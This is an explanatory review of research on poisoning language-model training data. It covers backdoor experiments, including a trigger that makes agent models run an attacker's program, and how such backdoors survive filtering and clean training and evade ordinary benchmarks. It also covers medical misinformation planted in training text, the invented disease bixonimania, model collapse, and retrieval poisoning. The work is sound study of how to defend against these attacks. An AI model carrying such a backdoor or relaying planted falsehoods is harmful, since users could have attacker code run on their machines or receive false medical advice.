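Anthropic's own account of the experiment says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Many readers have nevertheless taken the result to mean that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any language model, and less careful announcements encouraged this. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the paper's co-authors, announced the result under the paper's own title and wrote that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The Decoder also used the phrase "regardless of model size" in *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*.

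The largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 520 billion parameters would read 10.4 trillion tokens, and the 250 documents would make up 0.000004% of them. That share is 40 times smaller than for the study's largest model, a drop nearly twice as large as the one Souly and colleagues tested across their four standard models. The steady results so far are a reason to expect a similar number of documents to still work, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

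Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, because the model only has to stop writing coherent text when it sees the keyword. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour. They trained models to carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer, and planted a backdoor that made them download and run an attacker's program. After poisoning the first stage of training, they put the models through three further stages with clean data. They then gave each model about 1,000 prompts with the trigger and counted a prompt as a success if the model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. These are the results for a trigger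 that never occurs in ordinary text:

| Parameters | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

With a second trigger, which can occur in a user's normal request, 250 documents also had no effect on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The comparison with Souly and colleagues isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens. Their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poisoned text in the gibberish experiment. But even 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, produced the command on only 1.4% of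 prompts.

The table doesn't support the idea that this behaviour takes a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training text. Fifty thousand documents worked on 20.8% of prompts in the middle-sized model and on about 1% or less in the other two. Each row is a single training run, and results vary widely between runs. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text, the attack worked on 0.3% to 9.4% of prompts across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, all below the 20.8% that another run reached with a quarter of that share.

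When the poisoned share rose to 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the attack became much stronger. The 4 billion model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with the second trigger and 10.5% with the first. For the smallest model, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1%. All three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in this part of the study, so the larger models learned more from the same number and share of poisoned documents.

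### Data selection and later training

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training text. An outsider's page first has to survive the developer's selection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen web page would get through. They used saved copies of pages and posted nothing. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts the text kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality:

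0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 comments into the training text, an attacker would therefore have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. But they take the figure of 250 from the gibberish experiment, and their planted comments averaged only 37.5 words. Together, 250 such comments would contain roughly 3% as much text as Souly and colleagues used. A page of mostly random tokens would probably also pass the filters less often than the readable planted comments did.

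Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two thirds of planted claims kept their meaning. Anthropic argues that access to the data has always been the attacker's main difficulty, and that someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make it longer. The 250-document experiment didn't test one long page against many short ones.

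A backdoor can weaken as the developer continues to train the model. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models further on clean text, the German trigger gradually lost its effect, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

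The researchers also imitated safety training by giving the poisoned models German questions with English answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. With Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. The test favoured the developer because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to rely on general safety training, which might not cover it.

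Hu and colleagues' later training, which did not target the backdoor, barely weakened it. With the second trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. Clean training has had mixed results in other studies. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that had always worked in a released model still worked in 7% to 20% of tests after developers fine-tuned the model on clean data. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, without a trigger. Fine-tuning removed more of this preference from larger models, leaving about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and less than 15% in one eleven times as large.

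"Permanently" is therefore too strong a word for the 250-document result, but a developer can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal one either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On prompts without a trigger, the fully trained models almost never issued the attacker's command. The researchers recommend checking what a model is about to do. Software can block a dangerous command or ask the user to confirm it, whatever caused the model to issue it.

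### Cases where the share matters

More clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters to answer in German when a prompt contains the name Michael, using training data whose answers were only lists of whole numbers. Five thousand poisoned examples alone had no effect, but adding clean examples made the German answers appear, and adding more made them more frequent. When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers rose from 0% without poison to a peak of 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, then fell to 0% when all of them were. Someone who tests suspicious data by training a model on that data alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

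This backdoor would also be hard to filter out, because none of the examples contains the behaviour. In a similar case, from a study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the character in the first film, which no training example had mentioned.

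Indiscriminate poisoning works differently from a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with various shares of random poison and compared them with clean models of the same size. The damage approximately followed a power law:

D ≈ C × s^a

Here D is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, s is the poison share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a is 1, halving the share halves the damage, and if a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. The exponent a therefore determines how much adding clean data reduces the damage.

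The exponents Halder and colleagues measured for a were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. According to a standard argument, a should be 2, because training brings a model close to a minimum of its error, where a small change caused by poison raises the error only in proportion to the square of that change. The researchers think that rare, extreme examples are responsible for the difference. Training has to limit the influence of such examples to keep out poison, which also loses some true information.

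They worked this out exactly for a simplified linear model. When the ratio of parameters to examples is fixed, for example at about one to one, the exponent is q/(q + 2), where q is smaller if extreme values are more common. When examples far outnumber parameters, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so halving the share reduces the damage by 29% and 50% respectively. The idea that real language models follow the same mathematics is still a hypothesis, and the experiments did not include backdoors.

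### Poisoning as a protest

Some people poison data openly, to protest against AI or to stop companies from using their work. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people who work in the AI industry launched a project called Poison Fountain in January 2026. They ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information, so that programs collecting training data will pick it up. Red Hot Cyber writes that this makes models less accurate but does not report measuring any effect.

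The project's stated aim is to degrade models in general, so the power law is a better guide to its chances than the figure of 250. It would need about 2.1 million pages to make up even 0.1% of the pages in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl, and those pages would then have to pass each developer's filters. Commenters in *Poison Fountain*, an online discussion of the project, doubted that it would achieve much. One argued that many recent improvements come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, and that poisoned web pages wouldn't affect this stage. Developers can also keep using text they collected before the project began, although their models would then have less information about recent events.

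Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists do something similar with pictures. It makes changes that are hard for people to see but teach an image generator a false association, so that the generator learns from a picture of a dog, for example, as if it showed a cat. It targets one word at a time, which makes it closer to targeted poisoning than Poison Fountain is. In its developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could change what a generator drew for a chosen word. The developers poisoned the models themselves, so the results don't show that artists have damaged a commercial generator.

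## Medical falsehoods in training text

A language model trained on a false medical claim can repeat it in response to an ordinary question about the illness, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. But true text about the same illness in the training data may make the model less likely to repeat the claim. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much false text is needed to affect a model's answers, using a simulated attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers have often used to train language models.

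### Where strangers can write about medicine

The researchers searched The Pile, which combines 22 smaller collections, for 60 medical terms, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, they found more than 14 million mentions, and about 4.5% of all documents contained at least one. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of particular drugs were among the rarest. Planting falsehoods about a rarely mentioned drug should be easier than planting them about a common illness, since there is less true text to dilute the false articles.

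Alber and colleagues then sorted the 22 collections by whether a stranger could plant false text in them if someone assembled The Pile again today. They classed seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub and YouTube subtitles. Most of the other 15 have some form of review or come from a single known source. Two of the 15 come from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical research. PubMed supplied most of the mentions of the 60 terms, but a significant share came from Common Crawl.

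The researchers counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors remove most vandalism, although they acknowledge that a well-timed edit could still get into a copy of the site. Reviewed text can also become outdated. TechSpot notes that PubMed describes tests and treatments that have since been superseded by better evidence.

### From 1% of the text to 0.001%

The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write the false articles in the style of medical research. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the lead researcher works, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team produced 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100.

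The researchers first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each. They trained one on only the original text. For each of the other six, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of that text with false articles about one of the three medical fields. They later trained models with 4 billion parameters on text with smaller shares of false articles. The table lists some of the shares and the amount of false text calculated from them.

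| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Poison share | False text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 1% | 314 million |
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 0.5% | 157 million |
| 4 billion | 104.7 billion | 0.1% | 105 million |
| 4 billion | 104.7 billion | 0.001% | 1 million |

The highest dose was about ten times the combined length of the 50,000 articles, so the model was probably trained on each one about ten times. An attacker would have trouble getting the same repetition by planting copies, because developers usually remove duplicates.

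The researchers tested the models by having them continue the beginning of a sentence, such as the name of an illness followed by "treatment" or "risks". They reviewed hundreds of these passages by hand. The models poisoned with 0.5% or 1% false text made more false claims about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful text about medical topics that the false articles didn't cover, according to TechSpot.

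The smallest dose that had a statistically significant effect was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, or about 1 million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. At the price above, those articles would cost a few dollars. But the evidence for this effect is weak. Carew, who reviewed the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If the poison had no effect, an increase at least this large would still occur by chance in about 4% of such experiments.

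TechSpot writes that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. Small models also get medical facts wrong without poisoning, so this figure doesn't show how much poisoning increased errors unless it is compared with the figure for a clean model.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the poison must make up the same 0.001% of LLaMA 2's 2 trillion training tokens. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker might need far fewer articles, but their backdoor used a keyword that hardly any clean text contained. Training data includes a great deal of true text about vaccines, so the share of poisoned text may matter more for a false vaccine claim. Nobody tested the estimate on LLaMA 2. The researchers poisoned only small models they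 had trained themselves, although according to NYU Langone's summary they put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

Carew mainly criticizes the study for using only one training collection. The researchers also inserted the false articles directly during training, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed a developer's filters.

### Why the exam scores didn't fall

Developers usually measure a model's medical knowledge with collections of exam questions. Alber and colleagues used five, drawn from sources such as US medical licensing exams, Indian entrance exams and the abstracts of research papers. Models sometimes favour a choice because of its position in the list, so the researchers also averaged the results over every order of the choices. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five collections.

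One reason is that the exams mostly test other facts. The false articles covered about ten terms in each field, while the US exam alone has 1,273 questions from all of medicine. If 13 of these questions concern a poisoned topic and the poison makes the model get five more of them wrong, its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. The score also varies by chance with the choice of questions, with a standard error of up to 1.4 points.

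The exams can also miss false answers that a patient would see. In a multiple-choice test, the software takes the answer the model rates most probable, but a model that writes freely doesn't always give its most probable answer. If poisoning raises the probability of a false answer from 5% to 20% while the true answer stays at 60%, the exam score doesn't change, but about one in five free answers is now false. Small models may also do little better than guessing on these exams, in which case poisoning could hardly lower their scores.

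Other ways of planting medical falsehoods can also leave test results intact. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) described how changing 1.1% of a model's parameters could insert false biomedical facts. The researchers confirmed this with 1,025 false facts, and the model still did well on other biomedical tasks. The attack requires access to the model itself. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) examines attacks through the instructions a model receives and through fine-tuning.

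Alber and colleagues tested for poisoning by asking models open-ended questions about the topics they had poisoned. A developer could use the same method but would have to guess which topics to ask about.

### Three remedies that didn't help

The researchers tried three ways to repair the poisoned models after training, but none significantly reduced the amount of harmful content. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers. They gave the model the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts along with each question. They also fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions with correct answers, going through the set ten times.

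The first two tests could easily have missed a real improvement. They used the model with 0.001% poison, in which the increase in harmful content was barely measurable, so a remedy that halved it would probably have gone undetected. The test with abstracts also had at most 30 questions. Alber and colleagues warn that their models, unlike commercial chatbots, had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of added documents. The fine-tuning test is stronger evidence because that model had 100 times as much poison and therefore more to repair.

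### Checking answers against a graph of medical relations

The researchers' own defence leaves the model unchanged and checks its answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between pairs of concepts. They used a graph called BIOS, which software had compiled from PubMed, and cut it down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links.

Suppose a chatbot writes that aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke, which is bleeding in the brain. The check has four steps:

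1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into claims with three parts, here "aspirin", "treats" and "haemorrhagic stroke".
2. A smaller language model converts each part into a list of 768 numbers, which are similar for phrases with similar meanings. The software uses these to find the closest entries in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The software looks for a link of this kind between the two concepts. The graph has none between aspirin and haemorrhagic stroke, so the claim counts as false.
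4. If the claim contains a negation, the software reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" therefore counts as true.

The check flagged 91.9% of harmful passages, a figure known as recall. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, which is its precision. The study also combines the two in a single score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

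The check is less practical than these figures suggest. It classified 78.1% of the test passages correctly. Together with the recall and precision, this implies that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, most answers would be harmless. If 50 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch about 46 of them but also flag more than 500 of the other 950.

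When the researchers skipped the first step and tested links taken directly from the graph, mixed with scrambled ones, the check found 98.8% of the scrambled links and raised no false alarms. Most errors must therefore come from extracting the claims or from gaps in the graph. If the graph has too few links, the check flags almost everything. With UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies from the US National Institutes of Health, it recognised only about 11% of true claims. For example, UMLS had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

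The check flags a correct answer that mentions a new finding if nobody has added the finding to the graph yet. In the fourth step, the claim that a drug doesn't cause a side effect counts as true if the graph has no link between the two, even if doctors have recently discovered that it does. The three-part claims also have no obvious place for a dose or a patient's age, so an answer that recommends the right drug at a dangerous dose could pass.

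NYU Langone says the check runs on consumer-grade hardware and works with any model. In the study, though, the first step depended on GPT-4, a commercial model whose training data is not public.

### An invented disease called bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran a similar experiment on the open web. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They published two blog posts about it and then two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Google's Gemini described it as a real condition "caused by excessive exposure to blue light". Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare".

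Anyone who read the preprints could have seen they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that he works at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The text states that the entire paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A language model learns from the surrounding medical prose as well as from these jokes. In Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School says that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing.

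Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots given only symptoms first listed conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A viral post later claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter aicentral traced that number to OpenAI's unrelated estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day. None of these accounts reports harm to a patient.

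*Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, also published an article that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the article in 2026. Until then, software that builds a knowledge graph from published research could have recorded the disease as fact, and Alber and colleagues' check might then have accepted it.

### Training or retrieval

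The dates suggest that the first answers came from retrieval, although Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment to show how text gets from Common Crawl into a model's training data. The Greek newspaper To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, about a month after the first blog post. According to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, the first preprint appeared on 26 April, so Copilot can't have used it. A month is also very little time to collect a blog post, train a model on it and release the model. A chatbot that searches the web could have found the blog posts as soon as a search engine listed them.

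Copilot's answer alone doesn't prove that it had found anything, because a language model may call any unfamiliar medical term a rare condition. Gemini's answer is better evidence because it mentioned blue light, which the name bixonimania doesn't suggest, so that detail probably came from the team's posts. The team had an unusually easy target because the topic was a complete data void, with no honest pages about the disease before they invented it.

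Later answers are harder to explain because by 2025 the preprints had been online long enough to enter the training data of new models. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl and live web access as possible routes. In its April 2026 report on the experiment, the journal *Nature* wrote that ChatGPT had called the disease probably made up or a fringe idea, while the AI search engine Perplexity had described it as emerging. Straight Arrow News tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in May, and all three said it was not a real disease.

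The chatbots may have found the news reports through a search, or their developers may have changed the models. Google attributes the earlier answers to older models, and OpenAI says its current models give more accurate health information. Asking the same version of a chatbot about bixonimania with web search on and then off would help distinguish the two explanations. Osmanovic Thunström doesn't describe such a test in her interview with Scientific American.

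## Models trained on text that other models wrote

A research team planted the preprints about bixonimania that reached chatbots. Training text can also deteriorate unintentionally, when people publish what language models write and developers collect it to train new models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases (the tails of the distribution). In the late stage, its output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

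### Nine generations of a small model

The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it every passage of 64 tokens from that collection and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on the artificial text, had it write another collection, and continued for nine generations. They ran the sequence five times.

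On real Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity (lower is better) was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the genuine articles. Shumailov and colleagues report that training on generated text alone raised later models' perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the genuine text, they found only minor degradation. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) interpret the curves in the 2023 preprint of Shumailov and colleagues' paper as showing a milder effect, with an early rise that levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model.

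The output became narrower and stranger. Later models mostly wrote text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some passages that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about the masons who built medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers tried penalising repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

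### A hundred values, a hundred times

The same process can be worked out for a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw 100 values from one with variance σ², where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Then estimate its mean and variance by maximum likelihood, which chooses the estimates that make the sample most probable. For a normal distribution, these are the sample's average and

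estimated variance = (1/100) × the sum of (value − sample average)²

Draw 100 new values from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance, and repeat.

The estimated variance is slightly too low on average, because the sample average lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does. With n values, the expected estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is 0.99 when n is 100. Each round starts from the previous estimate, so these factors multiply:

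expected variance after t rounds = 0.99^t × σ²

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance is left on average (0.99^100 = 0.366). A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, and Shumailov and colleagues proved their theorem for this version. The variance still shrinks to zero eventually because random errors multiply from round to round, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. The estimated mean also drifts from the true mean because nothing corrects it. Larger samples slow the process. Even without the correction for bias, 10,000 values per round would leave 99% of the expected variance after 100 rounds.

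### What happens to rare events

Suppose the values are daily river levels, and a town floods when the level is more than three standard deviations above the mean. In the original distribution, a flood happens about once in two years. With 37% of the variance left and the mean unchanged, the model would predict a flood about once in 7,700 years. Its estimate of the average level would still be correct, so a test on ordinary days might not reveal the fault.

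Categories can vanish completely. If 1 in 100 patient records mentions a certain disease and a model generates 100 new records with the same frequencies, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model fitted to those records gives the disease a probability of zero, so it can't reappear in later generations. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare events often concern marginalised groups. Earlier work cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) found that such feedback loops disproportionately harm the representation of minority groups.

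Total collapse, in which everything shrinks to a single category, takes much longer than the loss of rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. They take the loss of rare cases more seriously.

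### Replacing data or adding to it

These calculations assume that each generation's data replaces the previous data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories, then had each new model write another collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on the original kind of story rose over successive rounds. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment also came from models.

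The error rose faster when the software favoured the most probable words. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text with a method that favours probable continuations, which may have hastened the decline they observed.

For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared an earlier formula for replaced data with their own for accumulated data:

error when replacing = C × n

error when accumulating = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

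Here n is the number of rounds and C is the error of the first model, which is fitted to real data. In round n, the newest batch makes up 1/n of the accumulated data, so its random error adds 1/n² as much to the squared error as the first batch's did. The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

A third method shows whether the larger dataset or the old data makes the difference. Its dataset grows as fast as the accumulated one, but the newest model generates all of it. The table gives the errors as multiples of C.

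| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the middle column, the error grows slowly but without limit. Keeping the old data, including the real data, therefore stops the growth. *Context Collapse* (2026) also proves that the error in linear regression grows without limit when data is replaced and stays bounded when all of it is kept.

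Keeping the data from every round also prevents most of the narrowing of the normal distribution. Round t then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100t²) instead of 0.99. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is still 98.4% of the original, although only 1% of the values are real. Under the model, the two-year flood would occur about once in 2.2 years.

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2024 study, call full replacement highly unrealistic, because developers don't delete the text already on the internet after training a model. But a developer may train on only a sample of the accumulated data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to stabilise in this case too, though nobody had proved this when they wrote.

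The bound applies to average error, which can stay low while rare cases disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces. Keeping the old data slowed the decline without stopping it. The faces generated later still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare data even under realistic conditions, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

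### Theory on mixtures of real and synthetic data

Some of the disagreement about mixed data comes from how researchers define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because they reserve the word for error that keeps growing.

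In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if more training data no longer improves it. They found that this can happen when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. An average has the same limit, because a fixed share of wrong records shifts it by the same amount at any dataset size. A 1% share usually causes only a small shift, so a model that has collapsed in this sense may still be useful. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same limit and attributes it to mixing synthetic and real data during training, since training in two stages removed it.

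Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that under standard statistical assumptions, maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also constructed cases that break some of these assumptions, in which collapse comes arbitrarily quickly even though the original data is still in the training set. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) studies models that estimate category frequencies and finds that the estimates only get worse without new information from the real source.

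Other researchers have calculated how much weight real data should get. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the best weight is about 0.62 when there are equal amounts of real and synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same weight for one type of regression and a weight of at least one half in every case it covers. A developer must know which data is real to apply these weights, but text from the web isn't reliably labeled as real or synthetic.

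### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. About 30% of .com pages contained such text, compared with about 6% of .gov and .edu pages.

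Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew reached a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Other studies count only new material. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes a study that classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, and linked the increase to less variety in meaning. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% for more than a year. The AI share of all pages can still rise while the share of new articles stays steady, because people wrote most of the older pages.

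An early count found less AI-generated text on Wikipedia. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) flagged just over 5% of new English articles, using detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of older ones.

All these counts depend on software that makes two kinds of mistake, flagging human text and missing AI text. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages collected before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On test collections that it had not trained on, it caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English texts, but only 36% of those in other languages. A simplified version of their correction is:

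true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector flags 18% of English-only pages, the true share is (0.18 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or 20%. The estimate for other languages is weaker. The test texts came from 2023 models, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the tests didn't cover.

Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector but did not correct for its errors. Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting for that false alarm rate and a detection rate of 72% raises their estimate from 10% to 13%, far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found for English. Pew's settings produced fewer false alarms, so they may have missed more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, about 42%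 of the total, and Pew mentions no such limit. The figure for English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Developers filter the text they collect, so these percentages don't measure the share of synthetic data in a training set. Most of these studies also count a page as AI text if a person wrote it and then polished it with a chatbot. Such a page can contain new information about the world, unlike text that a model generates only from what it has learned.

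### Synthetic text that developers choose

Some developers deliberately train on machine-written text. Unlike those who collect chatbot output from the web, they control the source material and can discard bad output. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested one round of large-scale training and found that web text rephrased by a model could help when mixed with natural text. Textbook-style text composed by a model often made results worse, even when mixed with a large share of natural text. The difference may arise because rephrasing starts from an existing page, so rare facts can come from the page instead of the model's memory.

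*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models kept their performance over one to three rounds when 10% to 20% of the data was synthetic. The paper predicts that the risk of collapse rises as checking weakens, on a scale from strict verification to none. A check can supply information that the model lacks, for example by rejecting wrong answers to sums.

Good test scores could be misleading if the rewriting model had added test questions to its text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) looked for runs of ten words or word pieces shared with the tests. It found them in an average of 735 rewritten documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the source text, so rewriting had not increased the overlap. But Graf and colleagues found with their planted comments that rephrasing doesn't reliably remove falsehoods already on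 a page.

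## Planted web pages and documents that assistants look up

An assistant that searches the web or an organisation's own documents may repeat false text the day after it appears, even though the model was never trained on it. The text only has to be among the few passages that the model reads before it answers.

### From a question to five passages

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe retrieval in two steps. First, a small model called an encoder converts every passage in a database into a list of numbers and does the same with the user's question. Software then scores each passage by how well its numbers match those of the question. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results:

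score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

If two numbers represent each text, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 against one at (0.8, −0.6). In the second step, the language model writes its answer from the highest-scoring passages, often five. Chatbots on the open web usually send queries to a search engine instead, but they also end up with a short list of passages.

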